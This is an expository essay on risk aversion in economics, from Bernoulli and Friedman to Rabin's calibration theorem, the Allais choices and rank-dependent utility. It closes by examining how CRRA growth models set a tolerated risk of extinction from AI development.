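# Can risk aversion over money model AI developers' caution about catastrophic outcomes?

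## Risk aversion over money and the argument that it is declining marginal utility

People are risk averse over money if they prefer a sure sum to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. Someone who would rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing is risk averse. So is someone who pays more for fire insurance than the insurer expects to pay out. The usual explanation is that money has declining marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to its owner than the last. Economists draw this as a curve of utility against wealth that gets flatter as wealth increases.

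Economists now use the same curve well beyond insurance. Some economists who model the growth of artificial intelligence use it to calculate how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. A developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI systems, faces a similar choice because its work may earn it a fortune and may also cause an irreversible catastrophe. An investor also weighs a possible fortune against a possible loss, and economists have well-developed tools for describing an investor's caution. Whether those tools can also describe a developer's caution depends on what they measure.

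### Bernoulli's ducats

Early mathematicians valued a gamble at its expected value, which is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, imagined a very poor man who acquires a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the ticket's value depends on who holds it, so expected value alone cannot determine what a gamble is worth.

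Bernoulli's remedy was to average utility instead of money. A utility function, u, assigns a number to each outcome, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so one more ducat adds as much utility for the owner of 100 ducats as two more do for the owner of 200. Adding up these increments gives a logarithmic function, u(x) = b·log x, where x is the person's wealth and b is any positive constant.

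In his example, two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game. Each will end with 50 or 150, so the expected value is still 100. The logarithmic rule values this position at √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats. This is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds as good as the gamble. The gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent, here about 13.4 ducats, is the risk premium. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines it as the most income that someone would forgo to be rid of the risk. A player who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50 has a premium of only about 6.4.

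The rule also accounts for insurance. In Bernoulli's example, a Petersburg merchant has goods worth 10,000 rubles on a ship from Amsterdam, at a time of year when five ships in a hundred fail to arrive. The expected loss is 500 rubles, and the insurer charges 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should buy the policy if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it to him. At those levels of wealth, both gain expected utility even though the premium exceeds the expected loss.

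### Friedman's two salaries

The modern form of the argument does not require a logarithm. In *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, the economist David Friedman compares a job that pays $60,000 a year with one that pays either $20,000 or $100,000 with equal odds. The expected salaries are the same, and he expects most people to take the first job. To explain why, he moves from the sure job to the risky one in small steps, each of which lowers the salary by a dollar in the bad outcome and raises it by a dollar in the good one. The lost dollars would have bought what people add as their income rises from $20,000 to $60,000, while the gained dollars buy what they add between $60,000 and $100,000. People buy the more important things first, so the exchange is a bad one at even odds.

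Risk aversion in the economist's sense describes a person's preferences about money, so someone who chooses a guaranteed salary can consistently spend every weekend hang gliding. One reader of Friedman's blog asked why economists then need the term. A reply in the same thread said it describes a consequence of declining marginal utility that matters in practice, such as people buying insurance.

Another reader doubted that anyone is ever offered the second job and suggested a more familiar choice, a sales job paying either a flat $60,000 or $40,000 plus 15 per cent of sales. The commission option pays more for anyone who sells more than about $133,000 a year, so people's choices will depend on how good they think they are at selling as well as on how they value money. Friedman's example avoids this difficulty by specifying the odds. In real choices people have to estimate the odds themselves,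 and a risky choice may reflect optimism about them just as easily as a nearly straight utility curve.

Friedman's argument also treats two claims as one. The first is that a risk-averse person's utility function is concave, meaning that each equal increase in money adds less utility than the one before. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in their survey of the field, *Risk and Choice*, note that risk aversion and concavity are mathematically equivalent under expected utility. The second claim is that the function is concave because later purchases matter less. The equivalence does not establish this, because an economist can construct the utility function entirely from a person's choices among gambles, and its concavity then describes those choices whatever their cause. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that concavity reflects both marginal utility and an attitude to pure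 risk. People's behaviour in small bets is also evidence against Friedman's explanation.

### Measuring the bend

Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves every choice among gambles as it was. A measure of how sharply u bends should therefore ignore such changes. The second derivative u″ fails this test, because it doubles when u doubles. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Kenneth Arrow, who worked independently, divided it by the first derivative u′, which is marginal utility, the worth of one more dollar:

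absolute risk aversion: A(c) = −u″(c) / u′(c)

relative risk aversion: γ(c) = −c · u″(c) / u′(c)

Absolute risk aversion is used for gambles of a fixed number of dollars, and relative risk aversion for gambles of a fixed share of a person's wealth. With logarithmic utility, u′ is 1/c and u″ is −1/c², so absolute risk aversion is 1/c, or about 0.000017 per dollar at a salary of $60,000, and relative risk aversion is 1 at every salary. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) restates Pratt's result that if absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, the premium for a given lottery falls too. For Bernoulli's two gamblers, for example, the premium is 13.4 ducats at a wealth of 100 and 6.4 at 200.

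Most applied work uses functions in which γ is the same at every level of consumption. This family goes by the name of CRRA utility, for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ln c if γ = 1

Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). At γ = 0, utility is linear in c, so only expected value matters. The figures below apply several values of γ to Friedman's risky job.

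| γ | Worth of a dollar at $100,000, if a dollar at $20,000 is worth 1 | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | $52,400 | $7,600 |
| 1 | 0.2 | $44,700 | $15,300 |
| 2 | 0.04 | $33,300 | $26,700 |
| 3 | 0.008 | $27,700 | $32,300 |

As γ rises, the certainty equivalent falls towards $20,000, the least the job can pay. We can also infer γ from a choice. For example, someone with CRRA utility who is indifferent between a sure $50,000 and even odds of $25,000 or $100,000 has a γ of 1.

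### Small risks and the part that variance plays

Investors often speak of risk as variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Pratt's approximation for small risks shows how variance gets into expected utility. Take a person with wealth w and a gamble z whose mean is zero and whose variance is σ². The risk premium π is the sure loss that the person finds exactly as bad as the gamble:

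u(w − π) = E[u(w + z)]

Here E stands for the probability-weighted average. If π and z are small, a few terms of a Taylor series do for each side. The left side is roughly u(w) − π·u′(w). On the right the term in z averages to zero, which leaves roughly u(w) + ½σ²·u″(w). Setting the two equal and solving for π gives

π ≈ ½ · A(w) · σ²

For a small risk, the premium is approximately half of absolute risk aversion times variance. For a person with $60,000, logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, the variance is 1,000,000 and the formula gives a premium of $8.33, which matches the exact answer to the cent. The formula is less accurate for Friedman's job, where the risk is large. It gives $13,300 at γ = 1, when the true premium is $15,300, and $40,000 at γ = 3, when the true premium is $32,300.

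This formula multiplies the variance by the curvature of u. If u is a straight line, u″ is zero, and so is the premium, however wide the spread. An expected-utility maximiser dislikes spread only because it takes dollars from situations where they are worth more and adds them where they are worth less. The premium also shrinks with the square of the stake, so cutting the stake to a tenth cuts the premium to roughly a hundredth. Bernoulli had already noted that the expected-value rule is accurate enough for very small gambles.

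Variance does not adequately summarize larger gambles. Suppose a third job pays $40,000 with probability 4/5 and $140,000 with probability 1/5. It has the same mean, $60,000, and the same variance as Friedman's risky job. But at γ = 1 its certainty equivalent is about $51,400, compared with $44,700 for the risky job, because the worst it can pay is $40,000 rather than $20,000.

Expected utility depends only on the mean μ and the variance σ² in two special cases. The first is quadratic utility, u(c) = c − (b/2)c², which has expected utility μ − (b/2)(μ² + σ²). This function peaks at c = 1/b, so it implies that more money beyond that point makes a person worse off. The second case combines exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−ac), with outcomes that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The certainty equivalent is then exactly μ − ½aσ². Absolute risk aversion is the constant a, so a poor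 person and a millionaire with the same a would pay the same premium to avoid the same gamble, which is hard to believe. A bell curve also treats equal deviations above and below the mean as equally likely, so it is a poor description of a venture with a small chance of disaster.

### Paying to make a loss less likely

Economists call spending that lowers the probability of a loss self-protection. A burglar alarm is the standard example, and a developer's safety work is similar in some ways. According to Gollier and colleagues, Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt found in 1985 that greater risk aversion, meaning a more sharply bent utility curve, does not always increase self-protection. In their example, with quadratic utility, it does so only if the probability of the loss is below one half.

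Even when only money is at stake, knowing γ is not enough to predict how much someone will spend on prevention. Suppose an owner with $100,000 and logarithmic utility may lose $60,000. A safeguard costs $6,000 and cuts the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, so on average it just pays for itself. If it cuts the chance from 20 to 10 per cent, the owner buys it, because the certainty equivalent rises from about $83,300 to $84,900. If it cuts the chance from 80 to 70 per cent, the owner declines, because the certainty equivalent would fall from about $48,000 to $46,100. In the second case the loss will probably happen even with the safeguard, and the owner would then have $34,000 instead of $40,000.

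### Fifteen years or thirty

Friedman's second case is about years of life, not money. A doctor tells a patient that a disease will kill them in fifteen years. An operation would give them a 50% chance of living thirty years and a 50% chance of dying during surgery. The expected number of years is fifteen either way. The patient most wants to have children and bring them up, and chooses the operation because thirty years is long enough for that and fifteen is not.

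Suppose each year of life is worth 1 point and bringing up children, which takes 25 years, is worth another 10. Fifteen sure years are then worth 15 points. The operation offers even odds of 30 years, worth 40 points, or death, worth none, for an average of 20 points. The patient would need 20 sure years to be as well off as with the gamble, so the certainty equivalent exceeds the expected value of 15 years by five years, and the risk premium is negative. Friedman says that years of life have increasing marginal utility for such a person. In this example, the increase occurs only in the year when the children are grown, and every other year adds 1 point.

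The same patient can also turn down Friedman's risky job. A single utility function, such as the logarithm of income plus the points for years of life, accounts for both choices. It is concave in money and, over the range that matters here, convex in years. A commenter on Friedman's blog likewise noted that economic theory allows for an agent who is averse to risk in one good and seeks it in another.

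The example strongly supports the limited conclusion that the curvature of u in one good gives no information about its curvature in another, so a patient's choices about salary don't predict their choices about surgery. Salary choices also can't be used to infer how many dollars the patient would trade for a year of life, or the difference in utility between being alive and being dead, which a growth model that includes extinction depends on. The example isn't evidence that people in general are risk-seeking over years of life. A patient with a goal that takes ten years to reach would probably decline the surgery.

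### Whether the idea carries over to other losses

Two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how far to take this. One drew on Friedman to argue that risk aversion in economics follows from the curvature of the utility function for consumption (the γ of CRRA utility) and is not a basic attitude, and concluded that the notion is quite meaningless for losses other than money. The other replied that it is just as meaningful there, as long as one is careful about utility and clear about how a person trades money against the other good. Children and years of life are real outcomes, as dollars are, and people can be averse to gambles in them.

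The second contributor added that the surgery example applies to money too, since people who will die unless they double their money will start to gamble with it. Bernoulli had described a similar case, a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. A fair toss for double or nothing would suit this man very well. Bernoulli set such people aside as exceedingly rare exceptions, but they show that thresholds can reverse a person's attitude to gambles in money just as they can in years. The claim that risk aversion is meaningless outside money therefore fails. Friedman's own point still holds, because he needed only that the utility curve can bend differently for different goods.

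The two ended up closer than they started. The first held that there are many kinds of risk aversion, each a way u can be nonlinear, and that an argument from any of them must explain clearly why u curves. For example, someone may prefer a given total number of human lives to be spread across the centuries rather than crowded into one. That preference produces one kind of risk aversion, and the opposite preference produces another. The second agreed on the straight line as the baseline but thought there was still a great deal to say about departures from it.

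Both were discussing aversion to gambles over something whose units a person values unequally. *Risk aversion*, a reference page on the same forum, distinguishes this from "pure" risk aversion, in which a person prefers the safe option even though the gamble offers more of what they value on average. A patient who accepted the scores of 15 and 20 points above, but still refused the operation because it was a gamble, would be risk averse in the pure sense. A function u over years cannot describe that patient if it has to equal those scores.

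Stating the outcome is harder than it sounds, because the curvature of u depends on the units in which the outcome is measured. A worker with logarithmic utility is risk averse over dollars but risk neutral if salaries are measured in doublings, a scale on which $44,700 lies halfway between $20,000 and $100,000. This seldom matters for money, because nobody quotes salaries in doublings. Catastrophes, however, have no agreed unit. The death of 99% of people and the death of everyone are close together on a scale of deaths, but may be very far apart on a scale of future generations. A person whose concern is proportional to the number of future generations is risk neutral on the second scale and can look strongly risk averse on the first. Likewise, a developer's attitude to the risk of catastrophe has no definite γ until somebody specifies what γ is measured over.

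## Whether declining marginal utility explains risk aversion even for money

David Friedman explains risk aversion by the declining marginal utility of money. This explanation can be wrong in two ways. A concave utility function may fit a person's choices but be concave for some other reason, or no plausible utility function may fit the choices at all.

### What u measures

*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) describes how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility its modern form, used gambles to measure utility. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and we set u(A) at 1 and u(C) at 0. If the person finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then u(B) is 3/4.

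That figure depends on which gambles the person would take. It may not match how good B is compared with A and C when all three are certain. Someone who hates gambling may refuse to give up B for the gamble until A is almost certain, even though B is only a little better than C. The method then puts B close to A on the scale.

Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1954 that economists were using the word "utility" for both quantities. Decision analysts later called the comparison between sure outcomes "strength of preference". James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin, and also David Bell and Howard Raiffa, proposed measuring a person's attitude to risk by how u curves when plotted against strength of preference rather than against dollars.

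Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by Bengt Hansson that shows why declining marginal utility should be distinguished from a dislike of risk. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and he turns down an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and that a second and third copy are almost worthless to him. Another owner might value three copies three times as much as one and still refuse the gamble because she dislikes risk, in which case declining marginal utility would not explain her choice.

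Alaoui and Penta show how to separate the two causes without giving up expected utility. They imagine a second good, a yardstick, which a person will trade against money. Let f(m) be the amount of the yardstick that the person finds exactly as good as m dollars when nothing is uncertain. Any decline in the worth of money then appears as a bend in f, and no gamble is involved. If the person's attitude to money gambles does not depend on how much of the yardstick they hold, u must take the form

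u(m) = g(f(m)), with g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α, or g(x) = x if α = 0

The number α measures the attitude to pure risk. It is positive for someone who dislikes risk as such and negative for someone who enjoys it. Absolute risk aversion then has two parts:

A_u(m) = α · f′(m) + A_f(m)

Here A_f is the bend in f alone. If f is logarithmic, the formula reduces to γ = 1 + α. Someone with a γ of 2 values Friedman's risky job at $33,300, which is $26,700 less than its average salary of $60,000. If f is logarithmic, $44,700 lies halfway in value between $20,000 and $100,000, so the declining worth of money accounts for $15,300 of this risk premium and dislike of risk for the other $11,400. But if f itself has a γ of 2, α is zero, and the declining worth of money accounts for the whole premium. We cannot determine from choices among money gambles which of these is true.

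### The reply that only choices are observable

Many decision theorists would say that the question has no answer and doesn't need one. On the view that Alaoui and Penta trace to Milton Friedman (David's father) and Leonard Savage, u represents only a person's attitude to gambles. If dislike of risk and the declining worth of extra money lead to the same choices, a theory of choice can treat them as one.

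This reply is adequate for prediction, but Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists also use expected utility to explain and prescribe choices. Stefánsson and Bradley object that to explain a choice in this way is to claim that someone chose an option because it had the highest expected utility, which requires utilities that exist apart from the choice. Policy advice requires them too, since the adviser needs them before anyone has chosen. The reply also undercuts David Friedman's own argument, since a record of choices cannot be the reason for those choices.

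Choices can sometimes separate declining marginal utility from aversion to risk over value itself. *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann, 2016) uses a test that involves two goods or two periods. Suppose a good year is worth 3 to someone and a bad year 1, on a scale worked out from trades between sure outcomes. One gamble offers even odds of a good year followed by a bad one, or a bad year followed by a good one. The other offers even odds of two good years or two bad ones. The total is always 4 in the first gamble and either 2 or 6 in the second, so both average 4. A person who prefers the first gamble is averse to risk over value itself. Declining marginal utility can't explain that preference, because the scale already accounts for it.

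The test works only if how much someone values one year does not depend on what the other year was like. Aumann concedes that this is a strong assumption, since someone who ate Chinese food today may want something else tomorrow. Alaoui and Penta's yardstick requires a similar independence, and they present the yardstick as a thought experiment before looking for real goods that approximate it. So the distinction between value and risk attitude is meaningful, but measuring them separately requires assumptions that economists can reasonably dispute.

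### Why small bets are a problem

A different objection is that, even if u is treated as a record of choices, there may be no plausible curve that fits those choices. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. His best-known example is an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave u who refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

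To see why, we can scale u so that losing $100 lowers it by 1 point. Since the person refuses the bet, winning $110 adds less than 1 point. If they were already $110 richer, they would still refuse, so another $110 must add less than losing $100 would take away at that wealth. That loss would take away at most 10/11 of a point, because it would remove only the last 100 of the 110 dollars that together added less than 1. The next $110 therefore adds less than 10/11 of a point, the $110 after that less than (10/11)², and so on. These limits sum to 11 points, so even an infinite prize would add no more than that.

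Utility losses, by contrast, grow as wealth falls. Because u is concave, losing a second $100 lowers utility by at least as much as losing the first, so losing $200 takes away at least 2 points. A person who is $200 poorer also refuses the bet. A gain of $110 would add at least 1.1 points for them, so losing another $100 must take away more than 1.1 points, and losing another $200 more than 2.2. By the same reasoning, each additional $200 lost takes away at least 1.1 times as many points as the $200 before it. Losing $1,000 therefore takes away at least 2 + 2.2 + 2.42 + 2.66 + 2.93, or about 12.2 points, while no prize can add more than 11.

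Nobody knows what they would choose at every level of wealth, but Rabin's result does not require this knowledge. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, and Stefánsson and Bradley quote versions in which the person refuses the small bet only up to a wealth of $300,000. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) has an example with a larger first bet.

| Even bet that the person refuses | Where they refuse it | Even bet that they must then refuse |
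|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | At every level of wealth | Lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | At every level of wealth | Lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Up to $300,000 | With $290,000: lose $20,000 or gain $160 billion |
| Lose $100 or gain $125 | Below $300,000 | With $290,000: lose $600 or gain $36 billion |

Estimates of γ show the same problem. Someone with $50,000 and CRRA utility who is just indifferent to the $100 bet has a γ of about 45. At that γ, Friedman's risky job is worth about $20,300, barely more than the worst salary it can pay. With a more ordinary γ of 1, someone with the same wealth would risk $100 on a fair coin for any prize above $100.20, and with a γ of 3, for any prize above $100.60. Kenneth Arrow had already shown that an expected-utility maximiser with a smooth u will always take a small enough share of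 a favourable bet. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, a chapter by Rabin, extends the point to stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and more, where the theory still predicts near risk neutrality.

The theorem counts against the theory only if people do refuse such bets, and *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) reports that they commonly do.

### Loss aversion, narrow framing and utility of income

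Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, concluded that economists needed a better explanation of risk aversion and proposed that it include loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If every dollar lost counts double, a person refuses to risk losing $100 to gain $110, because the loss counts as $200, but accepts a risk of losing $1,000 to gain $2,100. This doesn't imply absurd choices about larger bets, because the extra weight on losses is the same at every size of bet and does not build up as wealth changes.

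Rabin and Thaler also thought that people consider each risky choice in isolation (narrow framing). Most people's wealth is already uncertain because they own shares, may fall ill or may lose their jobs. Economists call these risks background risk. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* proves that a person with plausible background risk cannot do all three of the following: refuse small favourable gambles, take their background risk into account, and prefer one option to another whenever, for every level of wealth, it gives a better chance of ending up above that level.

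An even bet to lose $10 or win $11 shows why. For any level of final wealth, say $50,000, winning lifts a person over it if they would otherwise have finished no more than $11 below it. Losing drops them under it if they would otherwise have finished no more than $10 above it. When background risk is wide and smooth, the person is more likely to finish within $11 below the level than within $10 above it. If that is true at every level, the bet raises the person's chance of reaching each one, so anyone who prefers more money to less should take it, whatever the shape of u.

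Cox and Sadiraj defend expected utility by changing what u applies to. Rabin's theorem assumes that u depends on final wealth. In models of auctions, economists usually apply u to income instead, meaning the gain or loss from the gamble, and the theorem then does not apply because a person's starting point is always zero. Cox and Sadiraj construct a concave function of income that follows a square-root curve for gains and losses of up to $100 and is straight beyond that. Someone with this function refuses to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for $1,700. Beyond $100 in either direction, a dollar lost counts about 1.7 times as much as a dollar gained, so for large bets the function works much like loss aversion.

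Cox and Sadiraj's reply rebuts the claim that small-stakes risk aversion refutes expected utility in every form. But they concede that if people do refuse small bets as Rabin supposes, his theorem calls the final-wealth model into question. If utility depended on income alone, a person would put the same sum into a risky asset whether rich or poor. Cox and Sadiraj find this implausible and propose a more general utility function in which wealth and income appear separately.

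All these replies explain refusals by treating outcomes as changes from a starting point. David Friedman's explanation depends on levels of income, and a gain or loss of $100 barely alters what a household can afford. Bernoulli's merchant example and the growth models of AI also use levels of wealth or consumption. Loss aversion may well explain why people refuse small bets, but it is different from declining marginal utility.

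### The Allais choices

Rabin's theorem rules out plausible utility functions, but the French economist Maurice Allais had already found choices in 1953 that rule out all of them, plausible or not. Stefánsson and Bradley present these choices as being between lotteries with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
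| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is certain to make them millionaires. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, since they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

To test these preferences, we can set the utility of nothing at 0, the utility of $1 million at 1, and the utility of $5 million at some number k. L2 has an expected utility of 1, and L1 has 0.89 + 0.10k, so L2 is better only if k is less than 1.1. L3 has an expected utility of 0.10k, and L4 has 0.11, so L3 is better only if k is more than 1.1. No number satisfies both conditions. Because the utility curve affects the calculation only through k, no curve can fit both preferences, however steep or flat it is.

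In both pairs, the person weighs a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of winning nothing against a 10 per cent chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million. Expected utility theory gives that reduction the same weight whatever the starting chance. People with the Allais preferences think it matters more when the chance of winning nothing falls from 1 per cent to zero than when it falls from 90 per cent to 89.

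### Weighting outcomes by their rank

The economist John Quiggin published a theory in 1982, now known as rank-dependent utility, in which that one point can matter more near certainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a version in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, and argued that it describes rational choice and not merely common behaviour. She named the rule risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and starts from the utility of the worst. It then adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much:

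REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here pⱼ is the probability of receiving xⱼ or better, and r is the risk function, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that is less than certain gets less weight than its probability. With linear u, an even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 100, or $25. Using p² is equivalent to drawing from the gamble twice and keeping the worse result, which yields $100 a quarter of the time.

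The same weights allow the Allais choices. L1 is worth 0.9801 + 0.01(k − 1), so L2 is better whenever k is below 2.99. L3 is worth 0.01k and L4 is worth 0.0121, so L3 is better whenever k is above 1.21. Square-root utility gives a k of about 2.24, which is within those limits. Linear utility gives 5, which is too high, so with these weights a person also needs some declining marginal utility to make the Allais choices.

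Buchak assumes that people assess the probabilities correctly by their own lights and then decide how much the worse possibilities should matter to them. The risk function represents that decision, not pessimism about the probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley illustrate this with Ann and Bob, who agree about the odds and value money identically. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, and Bob will pay at most $3. Expected utility theory does not allow this difference, but Buchak's rule does if utility is linear in money for both and r(½) is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob.

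It can be hard to tell probability weighting from a curved utility function. With square-root utility and no weighting, a chance p of $100 is worth 100p² dollars, the same as with linear utility and the weight p². The two models give different values if we add $100 to both outcomes. An even chance of $100 or $200 is worth about $145.70 with square-root utility, a risk premium of $4.30, because both outcomes are now past the steepest part of the utility curve. With linear utility and the weight p², it is worth $125, and the premium is still $25.

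So a risk-weighting person with linear utility refuses the $100 bet at every level of wealth without any absurd consequence for large bets. They would risk $1,000 for any prize above $3,000. But Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Background risk again causes the difficulty. Suppose the person's other wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. With the weight p², wealth distributed this way is worth its average minus about 0.56 of its standard deviation. Taking the $100 bet raises the standard deviation by about 55 cents, which costs the person 31 cents, but it also raises the average by $5, so they should take it. Risk weighting, too, explains why people refuse only if they look at the bet in isolation.

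### Attitudes to chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that attitudes to risk differ from attitudes to money, but they reject her separate risk function, r. Buchak holds that r represents neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept, because Bob prefers $5 to a gamble that pays $5 on average, and he will act on that preference. Philosophers usually call an attitude a desire if the person who has it tries to make the world fit it.

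Stefánsson and Bradley treat chances as things that people want more or less of, like money. Suppose someone values money linearly, so that $50 is exactly half as desirable to them as $100. If they find a 50% chance of $100 less desirable than $50, they will take the $50 because of their attitude to the chance. Expected utility theory is the special case in which a chance x of a prize is always x times as desirable as the prize. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that this condition is a claim about what people may value, and that consistency alone does not require it.

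Experimental results fit the idea that the same increase in probability can be worth different amounts. In data that Stefánsson and Bradley take from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the median person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. The first five percentage points were thus worth $14 and the last five $22, although each increase adds $5 to the expected value. Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that such figures show only the rate at which people exchange money for chances. They don't show the separate shapes of the curves for money and for chances, so the measurement problem remains.

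Their framework also covers a preference that Buchak's does not. People will usually pay more to bet $10 on a coin they know to be fair than on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, even if they think heads equally likely on both. The fair coin guarantees them a half chance of winning, while the trick coin gives them either certainty or no chance. If chances have declining marginal desirability for someone, they should prefer the fair coin, just as someone with declining marginal utility for money prefers a sure $50 to a gamble that pays $50 on average.

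Preferring the fair coin implies here that a half chance of $100 is more than half as desirable as $100. If the person also prefers a sure $50 to that half chance, then $50 must be more than half as desirable as $100 too. So in this framework, a person who is cautious in both ways cannot value money linearly, and their caution reflects both a dislike of risk and the declining marginal utility of money.

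### Defences of expected utility

Describing the outcomes more fully can reconcile expected utility with the Allais choices. Winning nothing in L1 means having turned down a certain $1 million, and someone may regard this as worse than winning nothing in L3. If the two outcomes have different utilities, a utility function can fit both choices. If k is 1.2, the utility of winning nothing in L1 has to be lower than that of winning nothing in L3 by more than the difference in utility between $1 million and an ordinary win of nothing, as in L3. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued more generally that expected utility can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory can, if the description of each outcome includes the risk a person took to reach it.

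Redescribing outcomes to include the chooser's feelings preserves the expected utility formula, but declining marginal utility of money no longer explains the risk aversion. The same bank balance can then have different utilities, so utility no longer depends on money alone. Any choice might also count as rational if outcomes can include whatever the chooser felt about it.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that Buchak's theory differs less from expected utility theory than it seems to. People face many gambles over a lifetime, and if they judge whole courses of action instead of single bets, good and bad luck mostly cancel, so risk weighting leads to almost the same choices as expected utility. With linear utility and a probability p weighted as p², a single 50% chance of $100 is worth $25, but a bundle of 100 independent ones is worth about $4,718, or $47.18 each.

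Aumann bases a definition of risk aversion on a related idea. A risk-averse person who always takes the certainty equivalent instead of the gamble will, with probability one, eventually end up worse off by their own ranking of sure outcomes, provided that the gambles stay within bounds and do not dwindle away. But Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, disputes a well-known argument that refusing an even bet to win $200 or lose $100 is irrational. He reconstructs the argument from axioms and finds that it depends on an assumption that a defender of risk aversion has reason to doubt. Averaging also needs many separate gambles of similar size, so it offers little guidance for a single choice with everything at stake.

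It is not settled which theory of rational choice handles risk best. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue that expected utility theory rules out some reasonable preferences, that rival theories such as Buchak's have their own faults, and that no existing theory deals adequately with risk.

### Where this leaves γ

Declining marginal utility is still a good explanation of caution about large sums. Rabin accepts that it probably accounts for much of people's aversion to large financial risks. For someone with $50,000, a γ between 1 and 3 produces a premium of 11 to 33 cents on the $100 bet, which is too small to explain a refusal, but a premium of $15,300 to $32,300 on Friedman's risky job, which is easily large enough to explain one.

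Even for large sums, though, a γ estimated from gambles may partly reflect a dislike of risk itself. This matters when an economist uses the same u to compare sure levels of consumption, as growth models do, but not when the economist only wants to predict choices between other gambles over money. At a γ of 2, doubling someone's consumption from $60,000 to $120,000 adds half as much utility as doubling it from $30,000 to $60,000. But if the person values sure sums logarithmically, and the rest of their γ is dislike of risk, the two doublings are worth the same to them.

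## Why the bend of the utility curve does not set the price of extinction

Growth models of AI apply γ to a choice that no insurance customer faces. A society must decide whether to adopt a technology that will probably make everyone much richer but may kill everyone. The decision depends on how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have plenty, which γ describes. It also depends on how much better it is to be alive than dead, which γ does not measure.

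### Extinction as zero consumption

The simplest way to include extinction is to treat it as having no money. Dead people consume nothing, so c is 0, and we can put that into the CRRA formula. Suppose a society can multiply its consumption by k but has to accept a one-time probability p of extinction. If γ is below 1, u(0) is zero, and the gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − p)·k^(1−γ) is more than 1. The tolerated extinction risk, meaning the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the model still recommends going ahead, is then

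p* = 1 − 1/k^(1−γ)

For a hundredfold gain in consumption, the tolerated risk of extinction is 90% at γ = 0.5, 37% at γ = 0.9 and 4.5% at γ = 0.99. It is zero at γ = 1 and above, because utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of extinction outweighs any gain.

At γ = 0.99, a large enough prize justifies a 90% or even a 99% risk of extinction, while at γ = 1, no prize justifies a risk of one in a trillion. Neither answer is believable, and the switch between them is even stranger, because nothing about human extinction changes between these two values of γ. The only change is in how c^(1−γ) behaves at zero, where nobody has ever made a choice.

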